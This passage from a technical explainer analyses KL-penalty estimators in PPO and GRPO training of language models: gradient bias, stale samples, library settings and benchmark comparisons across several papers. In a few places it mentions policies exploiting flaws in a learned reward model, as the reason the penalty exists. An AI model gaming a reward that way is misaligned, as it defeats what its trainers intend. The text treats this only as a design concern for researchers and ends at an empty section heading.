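Liu and colleagues describe k3's factor as a first-order approximation of the correct one, with an error of about ½(r − 1)². As the policy raises a response's probability far above the reference's, the correct factor keeps growing, but k3's never exceeds 1. K3's factor becomes very large in magnitude when the policy makes a response much less likely than the reference does. They call this asymmetry pathological and expect the cap at 1 to matter more late in training, when the policy assigns its typical responses much higher probabilities than the reference does.

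The average pull, however, depends on how the factor differs between responses, because a factor that is the same for every response has no effect on average. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.99 and the reference still gives it 0.5, the gradient of the reverse KL is only 0.045, while that of k3 in the loss is 0.49, more than ten times as strong. Almost all of k3's gradient comes from the rare B. In a batch of 100 samples with no B, which occurs more than a third of the time, k3 gives about 0.005, slightly less than the 0.007 from k1. A single B in the batch raises k3's gradient to about 0.49. When a policy has nearly stopped producing a response that the reference produces often, k3 in the loss therefore pulls hard on average, but almost all of the pull comes from batches that contain that response.

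The description by Liu and colleagues fits the opposite situation better. Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.01. The reverse KL then has a gradient of 1.15, and k3 in the loss gives 0.49. If the reference probability is 0.0001, the reverse KL's gradient doubles to 2.30, while k3's rises only to 0.50. For this logit, the forward KL's gradient is π(A) − π_ref(A), so it cannot exceed 1. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to guard against this situation, in which a policy scores well by repeating text the reference would almost never write.

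k3's lower variance as a measurement does not carry over to its gradient either. In the original example, with the policy at 0.8, the gradient from k3 in the loss has a standard deviation of 0.45 per sample, compared with 0.26 for k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of k3's factor is the chi-square divergence χ²(π_ref‖π), the same quantity that makes k3 unreliable as a measurement when the policy has moved far away.

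They also discuss a penalty that avoids large factors on both sides. It comes from MiniMax-01, a language model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The penalty's factor is π − π_ref, which always lies between −1 and 1, and it minimizes half the summed squared difference between the two models' probabilities. In the running example, its gradient is 0.096. The formula makes sense for single tokens but not for whole long responses, whose probabilities are so small under both models that the difference would be practically zero.

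### Where training settles

If the reward is constant, both directions of KL lead back to the reference. Once the reward favors some responses, they lead to different policies. Maximizing E[R] − β KL(π_ref‖π) means that for each response, the reward plus the marginal benefit from the penalty, βπ_ref/π, must equal a common constant c. Solving for the policy gives the optimum that Tang and Munos state:

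π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − R(y)),

where c is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Under the intended penalty, a response loses probability exponentially as its reward falls behind. Here it loses probability only in inverse proportion to c − R.

Suppose the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, β is 0.1, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. With the reverse KL, the optimal policy has odds of e¹⁰ to 1 in favor of A, so it produces B about once in 22,000 responses. With k3 in the loss, it produces B about once in 21. Now suppose the reference produces A only once in a million responses, as it might if A were a string that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The optimal policy then gives A a probability of about 2% under the reverse KL and about 90% with k3 in the loss, though training would reach that point only if the policy sampled A. At the same β, k3 in the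 loss therefore restrains the policy much more than the reverse KL in the first case and much less in the second.

Tang and Munos tested the difference on a table of 100 possible responses, small enough to compute the exact gradient. They drew the reference's logits from a standard normal distribution and added a second set of normal draws to get the starting policy's logits. Each gradient estimate used four samples by default, the learning rate was 1, and they repeated each experiment 100 times.

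They first measured the error of the gradient estimates against the exact gradient. As the number of samples grew, the error of the correct estimate kept falling, while the errors of k1 in the loss and k3 in the loss leveled off, which indicates bias. They then used each gradient to minimize the KL with no reward. The correct gradient brought the KL down as expected, and k3 in the loss did so more slowly. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose over time, which they attribute to zero-mean noise moving the parameters at random.

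In the third experiment, each response received a random reward and the policy started at the reference. The measure was KL(π‖π∗), the policy's divergence from the optimum for the intended objective. The correct gradient reduced this divergence, and reduced it further with more samples per step. Neither k1 nor k3 in the loss brought the policy closer to π∗. With more samples, the policy trained with k3 in the loss converged toward the forward-KL optimum instead, while its distance from π∗ stayed flat.

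*A Comedy of Estimators* includes a similar check on short binary sequences, in which the chance of a 1 at each position depends on how many 1s came before. The model has two parameters, and its gradient can be computed exactly. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, k1 in the reward had low bias, while k1 in the loss had lower variance but high bias. k3 had high bias and high variance in either placement. These experiments confirm the algebra, but a table of 100 responses and a model with two parameters can't show how much the error matters in a language model.

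### The case for k3 in the loss

Using k3 in the loss is still useful, even though it implements a different penalty from the one in the formula. The forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the policy equals the reference, and near that point their gradients agree to first order. With the reference at 0.5, a policy at 0.52 has a gradient of 0.020 under either divergence. At 0.6, the gradient is 0.097 for the reverse KL and 0.100 for the forward KL. A run with a strong penalty may never leave this region, and Tang and Munos expect the choice to make little practical difference there.

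The weaker pull on responses that the policy has raised far above the reference can also be an advantage. To learn a new way to solve a problem, a model has to give high probability to text that the reference rarely produces. The reverse KL's pull against this strengthens as the ratio grows, while the forward KL's does not. Liu and colleagues, who recommend k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, concede that k3's weaker constraint might help in some cases. This argument is more persuasive when the reward is verifiable, because unusual text is then less likely to be an exploit. The forward KL also strongly discourages the policy from dropping anything the reference often produces, which suits a team mainly concerned with diversity.

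Tang and Munos mention concurrent work that treats the forward KL as one option in a design space. They disagree in the case of the implementations they examined, which they call a "bug". The history of GRPO supports them, since *DeepSeekMath* wrote the penalty as KL(π‖π_ref) and adopted k3 as an unbiased estimate of it. A team can still choose the forward KL deliberately, but it then has to retune β. In the example with equal reference probabilities, k3 in the loss with β = 0.1 leads to the same policy as the reverse KL with β = 0.33. In the one-in-a-million example, the matching β for the reverse KL is 0.06, so there is no fixed conversion between the two.

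## Long responses and stale samples

Treating a response as a single action leaves out two features of real training. Each token in a response affects which tokens are likely to follow, and after the first gradient step on a batch, the samples come from the old policy rather than the current one.

### How a token affects later divergence

At position t, let dₜ be the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the sampled token given the tokens before it, and let gₜ be that token's score function. The log-ratio of the whole response is the sum of the dₜ, and its score function is the sum of the gₜ. For a single action, the correct gradient was the log-ratio times the score function. For a sequence, this becomes

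(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T)(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T),

which is the basic unbiased estimate that Tang and Munos give for whole responses.

Multiplying this out pairs every log-ratio with every score function. If the log-ratio belongs to an earlier token than the score function, the pair averages to zero, because the earlier token is already fixed when the program draws the later one. If both belong to the same token, the pair contributes to the gradient of the KL at that position. If the log-ratio belongs to a later token, the pair captures an indirect effect: making a token more likely also makes its continuations more likely, along with whatever divergence they contain. The full gradient is therefore

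∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[Σₜ gₜ(dₜ + dₜ₊₁ + … + d_T)].

Putting k2 in the loss at each token gives only E[Σₜ gₜdₜ]. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled prefixes (the tokens before each position) as fixed, so it omits the indirect effect. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient. Putting k1 in the reward keeps the indirect effect, because RL credits each token with all the rewards that follow it, and those rewards include the later log-ratios. Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent for a response treated as one action. The equivalence therefore holds only if the program computes k2 once, from the log-ratio of the whole response.

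The earlier two-token example shows the size of the gap. The policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.5, both for the first token and for the second token after A. After B, the two models agree. The KL is 0.193 for the first token plus 0.8 × 0.193 for the second, or 0.347. Raising A's logit at the first token increases the first part at a rate of 0.222. It also makes the policy reach the second divergence more often, which adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.193 = 0.031. The full gradient is 0.253, while per-token k2 gives 0.222. For A's logit at the second token after A, both give 0.177, because no tokens follow it.

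In a long response, the indirect part can dominate. If the models kept diverging at the same rate for 100 tokens after an initial A, the indirect part would be 3.1, fourteen times the direct part.

Leaving out a token's effect on later penalties also changes where training settles. Suppose a response has two tokens, where the first selects approach A or B to a problem and the second stands for the rest of the response. The reference selects each approach half the time, and reaches a correct answer 1% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.1, the policy learns to answer correctly more than 99% of the time after either choice, but it has to move much further from the reference to do so after A. Under the full penalty, the optimal policy therefore chooses A only 2% of the time. Under the partial gradient, the first token's penalty contains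 only its own log-ratio, and the policy settles at choosing A 49% of the time.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the penalty is for. Zhang and Ba compare the two versions as different objectives, one that penalizes a token for the divergence of everything after it and one that penalizes it only for its own. A team that wants the policy to explore unfamiliar reasoning might prefer the second. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) argues for the first. It derives a token weight for GRPO-style training that adds a correction for future penalties to the group-relative advantage, and extends the result from the KL to other f-divergences.

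GRPO's per-token k3 has a different problem. For a single action, k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL. Over whole responses, the forward KL averages over prefixes sampled from the reference. These prefixes don't depend on the policy's parameters, so there is no indirect effect to lose. But GRPO samples its prefixes from the policy. In the two-token example, the reference starts with A half the time, so the forward KL gives the second token's logit after A a gradient of 0.5 × 0.300 = 0.15. The policy starts with A 80% of the time, so per-token k3 gives 0.8 × 0.300 = 0.24. Tang and Munos conclude that per-token k3 does not produce even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. Per-token k3 also has almost no effect on the continuations of an opening that the policy now rarely samples. This weakens the case for k3 as a way to preserve diversity, although k3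 still pulls strongly on the opening itself.

### Noise in the full gradient

The full gradient is noisier than the partial one. Suppose a response has 100 independent tokens, each with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the policy and 0.5 and 0.5 under the reference. Independence removes the indirect effect, so the true gradient for each token's logit is 0.222. But the full-sequence estimate multiplies each token's score function by the sum of all 100 log-ratios, which averages 19.3. The estimate for each logit therefore has a standard deviation of 7.7 per sample.

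Tang and Munos describe two ways to reduce this. Their leave-one-out estimate applies the single-action baseline to whole responses by subtracting the average total log-ratio of the other responses in the batch. With many other responses, the standard deviation in the example falls to about 2.2 for every token. Their cumulative estimate drops the pairs that average to zero, so each score function multiplies only the log-ratios from its own token onward. The standard deviation is then 0.26 for the last token, which keeps a single log-ratio, but stays at 7.7 for the first token, which keeps them all. They see little room to improve the cumulative estimate because a useful baseline at each token is hard to compute. PPO's value network can supply one, because the rewards it predicts include the later penalties.

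They compared the estimates by distilling a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model into an 8-billion-parameter one, using 7,500 training problems from the MATH dataset and four samples per gradient. The larger model was the reference, and the only objective was to minimize the reverse KL over whole responses. Per-token k3 in the loss barely reduced the KL. The correct per-token gradient, which k2 in the loss produces, did reduce it. The full-sequence estimate reduced it faster despite its noise, and the leave-one-out and cumulative estimates were faster still. An accurate KL gradient helps most in this setup, because the models start far apart and there is no reward. In RL with a small β, the same error affects a much smaller share of each update.

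### Samples from the old policy

The reward term in PPO and GRPO contains the importance ratio ρ = π/π_old, which corrects for sampling from the old policy. When k1 is in the reward, the penalty is part of the advantage, so the ratio multiplies it too. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO's clipping also applies to the penalty. When clipping removes a token's gradient, it also removes the KL penalty's contribution to that gradient. GRPO's separate KL term has neither the ratio nor the clipping.

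Suppose the old policy gave A a probability of 0.8 when it generated a batch, and after several updates the current policy gives it 0.9. The reference still gives it 0.5. The gradient of the reverse KL is now 0.198, and k3 in the loss would give 0.400 on fresh samples. On the old batch, k3 gives 0.756, almost four times the intended 0.198. The old batch gives a larger gradient than fresh samples would because B, which has a much larger k3 factor than A, makes up 20% of the batch but only 10% of the current policy's output.

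Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identify the missing ratio and replace GRPO's k3 with ρ × k3. Since ∇ρ = ρ∇log π, the product rule gives

∇(ρ k3) = ρ(k3 + 1 − r)∇log π = ρ log(π/π_ref)∇log π,

where r = π_ref/π as before. The ratio reweights the samples. Because it depends on the parameters, it also supplies the sampling part of the gradient, which k3 in the loss otherwise lacks. On the old batch in the example, the average is now 0.198.

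The correction thus changes the penalty from the forward KL to the reverse KL, even on the first step after sampling. At that step ρ equals 1 and doesn't change the value of the loss, but its derivative still contributes to the gradient. A program that treats ρ as a constant corrects for the stale samples but still produces the forward-KL gradient, 0.400 in the example. With k2 in the loss, ρ must be held constant to get the reverse-KL gradient, because differentiating ρ as well gives the gradient of k2's biased mean.

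Zhang and colleagues also identify what k3 estimates in general. The unnormalized KL extends the KL to measures p and q whose totals need not be one:

UKL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) + Σ (q − p).

Averaging k3 over p gives exactly this, with the second sum coming from Schulman's control variate. That sum is zero for two proper probability distributions, so the ordinary and unnormalized versions have the same value and the same expected gradient. Their sampled gradients differ only by a constant multiple of the score function, which affects the noise.

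The paper derives a loss for each version in both directions. The reference in these losses is the old policy, so ρ is the only ratio involved. Each loss also contains the reward term −ρR, and β multiplies the KL part.

| Penalty | KL part of the loss, averaged over the old policy's samples | Factor on the score function |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_old) | ρ log ρ | ρ(log ρ + 1) |
| UKL(π‖π_old) | ρ log ρ − ρ | ρ log ρ |
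| KL(π_old‖π) | −log π | −1 |
| UKL(π_old‖π) | ρ − log ρ − 1 | ρ − 1 |

KL(π_old‖π) is an average over the old policy's samples, so its logarithm needs no ratio in front. Like clipping, all four penalties limit how far the policy moves from a recent copy of itself, not from its starting model. The program replaces that copy after a set number of steps or when the measured KL passes a target. For a frozen reference, the reverse KL loss would be ρ log(π/π_ref).

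Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on about 13,900 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. They compared their methods with GRPO and with DAPO, a GRPO variant that omits the KL penalty. The tests included problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, with scores averaged over 32 responses per problem. At step 400, with a context of 8,000 tokens, GRPO scored 37.5% on AIME 2024 and 33.5% on AIME 2025, and DAPO scored 54.4% and 44.7%. Training with their loss for UKL(π_old‖π) gave 59.4% and 47.0%. Their version for UKL(π‖π_old), which multiplies log π by a fixed factor instead of differentiating the whole loss, gave 57.1% and 50.7%.

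These gains are weak evidence for the corrected KL term. The new methods also changed the clipping, refreshed the reference, and adopted DAPO's prompt filtering and its penalty for overlong responses. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so a token at the upper clipping limit, with a ratio of 1.28, would get a penalty of about 0.000025, while advantages are typically near 1. On AIME 2024, fully differentiating the loss for UKL(π‖π_old) gave 45.4%, nearly 12 points below the fixed-factor version of the same penalty. The two have the same gradient until clipping applies, so the difference must come from the clipping or from chance.

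### The correction in DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek adopted ρ × k3 in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), mainly because of tokens that had become much less likely under the policy than under the reference. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 under the old policy that sampled it, 0.1 under the reference and 0.0001 under the current policy. Uncorrected k3 multiplies the token's score function by 1 − 1,000 = −999. Multiplying k3 by ρ changes the factor to 0.01 × log 0.001, or about −0.07. According to the paper, the large, unbounded factors cause noisy updates that accumulate, degrade later samples and make training unstable.

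The corrected term behaves like the reverse KL, so it lacks k3's strong pull toward responses the policy has stopped producing, which is a drawback for anyone who valued that pull.

DeepSeek-V3.2's single RL stage mixed reasoning, agent tasks and general human preferences. Rule-based rewards covered the first two, and a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt covered general tasks. The model's technical report says that different domains benefit from different KL strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, "can yield improved performance". This would make sense if the penalty mainly protects against errors in a learned reward, but the report presents the finding as practical experience and gives no figures for it.

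The other stabilizing measures in *DeepSeek-V3.2* concern the gap between the policy and the sampler:

- If a response has a negative advantage and its average log(π_old/π) per token exceeds a threshold, the program removes its reward term and leaves the KL term in place. Here π_old is the probability that the inference engine returned, so the test covers numerical mismatch as well as old weights.
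- When the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens, the training code applies the same cut to the current policy. This keeps the importance ratio valid. For r to average to one in k3, the reference would need the same cut.
- DeepSeek's models use only some of their parameters, called experts, for each token. The training code reuses the experts that the inference engine selected.

### Correcting a whole response

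A ratio for one token corrects the choice of that token but not the prefix, which the old policy generated. Correcting the prefix too requires multiplying by the ratios of all earlier tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* therefore describes ratio-weighted k1 and k3 in the loss as unbiased for the token-level KL only. None of the usual configurations it examines is unbiased for the KL over whole responses once the samples are stale.

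| KL term on samples from π_old | Choice of the current token | Prefix | Effect on later divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token k3 in the loss, no ratio | uncorrected | uncorrected | omitted |
| Per-token k3 in the loss, times the token's ratio | corrected | uncorrected | omitted |
| k1 in the reward, with per-token ratios | corrected | uncorrected | included, but with continuations from the old policy |
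| Whole-response k1 or k3, times the whole-response ratio | corrected | corrected | included |

The full correction is rarely practical because the whole-response ratio is the product of the ratios for every token. If the token ratios are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio for a 1,000-token response has a standard deviation of about 145. If the standard deviation per token is 0.01 instead, the whole-response figure is only 0.32. The full correction is therefore practical only when the policy has barely changed since sampling.

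Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, show that per-token ratios can still lead to the right policy if the penalty includes every later log-ratio. Their update multiplies each token's score function by

ρₜ[R − b − β(dₜ + dₜ₊₁ + … + d_T)].

The reference stays fixed during each round of updates. When the policy is optimal, its closed form implies that R − β(d₁ + … + d_T) equals β log Z for every response. The bracket therefore reduces to β log Z + β(d₁ + … + dₜ₋₁) − b, which depends only on the prefix. The score function weighted by ρₜ averages to zero after any prefix, so the expected update is zero whichever policy generated the prefix and the continuation. If the penalty contained only dₜ, the bracket would still vary with the continuation and the argument would fail.

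Their theorem also shows that no other policy has a zero expected update, provided the old policies cover the relevant responses and the parameters can adjust each token's probabilities independently. Away from the optimum, though, the update can point in a different direction from the true gradient. The guarantee also may not apply when advantages are divided by a group's standard deviation, as in GRPO.

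The practical version of the method gives up some of this exactness to limit noise. It caps each log-ratio at ±0.05 in the recommended settings and can ignore penalty terms beyond a fixed number of tokens, such as 32. In the team's math tests, a limited window did better than the full sum on AIME 2024, and per-token ratios did better than either no ratio or the geometric mean of the ratios over a response. The method also beat a GRPO variant with no KL penalty in all seven comparisons on stale data, by up to 2.58 percentage points. Because the method's reference is a recent copy of the policy, these results concern the stability of updates more than the value of staying near the starting model.

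Another approach avoids importance ratios. Tang and Munos note that, for samples from a different policy, the squared log-ratio of the whole response is the only regularizer that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The response's score function is then multiplied by R − b − β(d₁ + … + d_T), which equals β log Z − b at the optimum. Without a ratio, the score function doesn't average to zero over old samples, so the baseline b has to equal β log Z. The average of reward minus penalty over other responses to the same prompt equals that value at the optimum, but a baseline computed from rewards alone generally doesn't.

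*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) changes the divergence instead. It uses KL(π_sampler‖π), where π_sampler is the policy that generated the data, so the available samples already come from the distribution the penalty requires. One of its two ways of computing the gradient combines the per-token terms into a single residual for the response. Like the losses of Zhang and colleagues, the penalty limits how far the policy moves from its recent samples. Limiting drift from the starting model as well requires a separate term.

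## Library settings and training runs that compare the choices

Most teams use an open-source training library and set the KL penalty's estimator, placement and coefficient β in a configuration file. These settings determine the gradient used in training, and several groups have trained language models with different settings to compare their effects.

### Settings in the training libraries

*A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings that put k1 in the reward in three libraries.

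| Library | Settings for k1 in the reward |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

The penalty's placement and its estimator are separate settings, so users can easily combine them badly. Someone who picks k3 for its low variance and then moves the penalty into the reward to imitate PPO gets a gradient that can push the policy away from the reference. The naming is also confusing, since verl labels k1 "kl". According to the same paper, a fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss.

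Tang and Munos list Hugging Face's RL library TRL and the Allen Institute for AI's Open Instruct among their examples of code that differentiates a KL estimate token by token, and write that the pitfalls they describe may affect both. OpenRLHF has merged the k2 loss that Liu and colleagues recommend. This describes the code as of 2025, and a library can change its defaults in any release. A paper that reports "GRPO with β = 0.001" therefore leaves the penalty undefined unless it also gives the library version and these settings.

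Setting β to zero removes the penalty and the need for a reference model. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, this saves 14 GB of memory and the time to score every response a second time. A run with k1 in the loss still uses that memory and time, even though the reference model's probabilities don't affect the gradient.

### What β multiplies

Two programs can use the same β and restrain the policy by very different amounts, for example because one sums the log-ratio over tokens and the other averages it. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and its log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), averages 0.01 nats per token, for a total of 10. With β = 0.05, a program that subtracts β times the total lowers the response's reward by 0.5, half of what a correct answer earns. A program that subtracts β times the per-token average lowers it by 0.0005, and would need β = 50 to have the same effect.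 This mismatch arises when a program averages only one of the reward and KL terms. GRPO averages both over the same tokens, so response length doesn't change their relative weight.

When the penalty covers the whole response and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the closed-form optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). However long it trains, a model that starts out solving a problem 20% of the time can therefore reach only about 40% at β = 1, compared with about 88% at β = 0.3 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1.

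Normalization also changes the penalty's effective strength. GRPO divides the advantage, but not the KL penalty, by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards, so β acts as βσ would against the raw reward. That deviation is 0.5 when half the answers to a prompt are correct and 0.14 when one in fifty is, so the penalty is relatively weaker on prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. When all the answers in a group get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the penalty is the only term left.

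When k1 is in the reward and every response in a group earns the same task reward, group normalization cancels β. Suppose four responses to a prompt are all correct, with total log-ratios of 8, 10, 12 and 10 nats, and β is 0.001. The penalized rewards are 0.992, 0.990, 0.988 and 0.990. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The advantages would be the same with β = 1, because β scales both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation.

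An otherwise negligible penalty thus becomes as strong as the reward for a correct answer. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, σ is about 0.5, and a difference of 4 nats between two responses changes their relative advantage by only 0.008. As training succeeds and more groups become entirely correct, the penalty accounts for a growing share of the update.

Liu and colleagues describe the same amplification whenever rewards are nearly equal. In their example, rewards of 0.99999 and 1.00001 become advantages of about −0.87 and 0.87. They propose a floor on the standard deviation, such as 0.1, which would shrink the advantages of 1.41 and −1.41 above to 0.02 and −0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also works if the batch contains both correct and wrong answers.

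### k3 in the reward and k1 in the loss

*A Comedy of Estimators* contains the widest comparison on language models. The team trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, using the starting model as the reference. They sampled five responses per prompt, each at most 1,024 tokens long. The advantage was a response's reward minus the average reward of the other four, with no division by a standard deviation, so the amplification described above did not occur. The main runs used one gradient step per batch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The team tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

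With k3 in the reward, accuracy on the MATH test set collapsed partly or completely at every β, for both models. The algebra predicts a push away from the reference, but the size of individual penalties probably contributes to the collapse too. Suppose the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.0001 and the reference gives 0.1. Then k3 is 992, and at β = 0.05 the response loses about 50 points of reward, when a correct answer earns 1. With k1, the response would have gained 0.35. A batch of a few hundred responses can contain over 200,000 tokens, so some very unlikely ones will turn up.

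In theory, putting k1 in the loss only adds noise, so training should otherwise match a run with no penalty. Qwen's runs at low β did match it, but training was unstable at β = 1 and at a lower value, given as 0.3 in the paper's text and 0.1 in a figure caption. Llama's training was unstable at 0.05, 0.3 and 1 but not at 0.1. Because the noise grows with β, 0.05 should be no less stable than 0.1, so chance must have played a large part in which runs failed.

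Liu and colleagues saw much less trouble. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on about 7,300 math prompts, using eight responses per prompt, a temperature of 1 and β = 0.5. The reward depended on both the answer and its format. With k1 in the loss, the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those with no penalty. They repeated the comparison on the 7B version and reported average benchmark scores for both sizes. The math average covers six tests, and the general average covers three tests of science and broad knowledge.

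| Run | Math, 7B | General, 7B | Math, 1.5B | General, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| RL, no penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| RL, k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| RL, k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| RL, k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

Part of the disagreement about k1 probably comes from how the two teams scaled the reward. Putting k1 in the loss has the same effect as subtracting β from every advantage. In a GRPO group with six correct answers out of eight, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. With β = 0.5, these become 0.08 and −2.23, so the update still raises the probability of correct answers. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a group with four correct answers out of five gives advantages of 0.25 and −1. With β = 1, these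 become −0.75 and −2, so the update lowers the probability of every sampled response. The effect of subtracting β cancels on average over many batches, but a single batch can move the model a long way.

This can't explain Llama's failure at β = 0.05, where the subtraction is small. The models also differ, and *A Comedy of Estimators* suggests that Qwen2.5-7B tolerates noise better than Llama. Neither team compared both ways of scaling the reward on the same model and data, which would settle the question.

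In the larger runs by Liu and colleagues, the 7B policy trained with k1 in the loss tracked the run without a penalty for a while, then suddenly moved much further from the reference. Its reward and accuracy stayed about the same. They attribute the jump to occasional large steps caused by the added noise.

### Reusing a batch

Liu and colleagues took one gradient step per batch, so every response came from the current policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* took four steps per batch instead, and Qwen's training collapsed at every β with k1 in the loss but stayed stable with k1 in the reward. The paper suggests that stale samples made the instability worse.

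The two-response example shows why stale samples are so dangerous for k1 in the loss. If the old policy gave A a probability of 0.8 when it generated the batch and the current policy gives it 0.9, the score function is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. Its average over the old batch is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.10, whereas its average over fresh samples would be zero. The optimizer subtracts this gradient, which raises A's probability further above 0.9. If the policy had moved to 0.7 instead, the gradient would be positive and the update would lower A's probability further.

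The average gradient of k1 in the loss over old samples is −∇KL(π_old‖π). Zhang and colleagues use the opposite gradient to keep a policy close to a recent version of itself. On a reused batch, k1 in the loss therefore amplifies any change the earlier steps made, in addition to adding noise. PPO's clipping doesn't prevent this because it doesn't apply to a separate KL loss.

An experiment on diffusion language models fits this account. These models start from a response of masked tokens and fill it in over many steps, in no fixed order, so they don't provide the left-to-right token probabilities that GRPO needs. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) treat the whole response as one action. They replace its log-probability with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-probability and can be estimated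 by masking random tokens and checking how well the model predicts them. They then compute the KL estimate once per response and differentiate it as a loss.

Ou and colleagues compared k1, k2 and k3 on Sudoku puzzles, in a project that used eight updates per batch by default. With k1, the reward rose at first, swung wildly and then fell to zero midway through training. The KL estimate dropped far below zero and the gradient kept growing. This happens when an optimizer lowers log π(y) − log π_ref(y) on a fixed set of responses, because those responses become less and less likely and the logarithm has no lower limit. They attribute the collapse to the missing constraint. The calculation above suggests that the k1 term also drove the policy away from its earlier state.

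With k3, the reward stayed low, and both the KL estimate and the gradient had rare, extreme spikes. The whole-response form of k3 contains π_ref(y)/π(y), so a response whose log-probability is 10 nats lower under the policy than under the reference gives a ratio of about 22,000. Errors in the ELBO make this worse because they are exponentiated too. If the estimated log-ratio had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the ratio would be more than seven times too high on average. With k2, which only squares the log-ratio, training was smooth and reached the highest reward of the three.

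The formulas in this paper also show that the effect of a given β depends on how each term is normalized for length. The reward term raises the whole-response importance ratio to the power 1/L, where L is the number of tokens, and this divides its gradient by L. The k2 term, as printed, is not divided by L. With these formulas, β has 256 times as much effect on a 256-token response as it would if both terms were divided by L.

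These results support k2 over k3 when a program computes one estimate for a whole response. They are less relevant to ordinary GRPO, which computes the ratio one token at a time and so rarely produces values that large.

### k1 in the reward against k3 in the loss

*A Comedy of Estimators* compares k1 in the reward, the PPO choice, with k3 in the loss, the GRPO choice. Both trained stably. After 250 steps, the models answered questions from two math tests and college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores were averaged over 32 answers per question and three seeds. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6.21% higher on math and 19.06% higher on science with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Llama's gain was larger on math (15.94%) than on science (3.65%).

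These gains are all relative, so a 19% gain from a score of 50% would be about 9.5 percentage points. The paper presents better performance outside the training domain as a benefit of the unbiased gradient, but only one of the two models had a large gain there.

The comparison also holds β fixed, but the same β doesn't restrain the policy equally under the two penalties. Raising β lowered the scores with either penalty, so whichever one restrains the policy more at a given β will tend to score worse, whether or not its gradient is correct. The paper's measurements don't rule this out. During training, the forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as expected from a penalty that targets roughly that quantity, while the policy's entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward. The team concludes that these measurements don't explain the gap in scores.

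Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting the training reward against the measured reverse KL. They used an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model of the same size, the same 7,500 MATH prompts and four samples per gradient. At β = 0.001, the policy earned about the same reward at a given distance from the reference with the correct gradient as with k3 in the loss. With k1 in the loss, the policy had to move furthest from the reference to earn a given reward, whatever the value of β.

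The two studies can both be right. If k3 in the loss mainly changes how far the policy moves at a given β, it will look worse when runs are compared at equal β and about the same when they are compared at equal KL. Tang and Munos also kept the policy close to the reference in this experiment, unlike in their distillation experiment, so the two directions of the KL were nearly equal. Repeating the comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators* with β tuned separately for each penalty and scores plotted against KL would show whether any advantage remains.

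The runs by Liu and colleagues support the same conclusion. At β = 0.5, k2 in the loss, which gives the correct gradient, kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, and the reward varied less during training. Yet k2 scored slightly lower on average at both model sizes, by 1.8 points on math for the 7B model and 0.1 for the smaller one. A correct gradient did not by itself lead to better benchmark scores. The 7B model's math average was 41.4 with no penalty and about 30 with either one, so the strength of the constraint mattered much more in these runs than the choice between k2 and k3.

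Another experiment in *A Comedy of Estimators* gives a rough idea of how much scores can vary even when the average gradient is the same. The team trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct average gradient. All the runs with a correct average gradient beat k3 in the loss alone. Among them, k1 in the reward did best on math, while k3 in both places did best on the science questions. But these two configurations have the same average gradient, so the difference must come from noise, either in the gradient or from run to run. Differences of a similar size between other configurations are therefore weak evidence about the objective.

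### What might explain the gain on science questions

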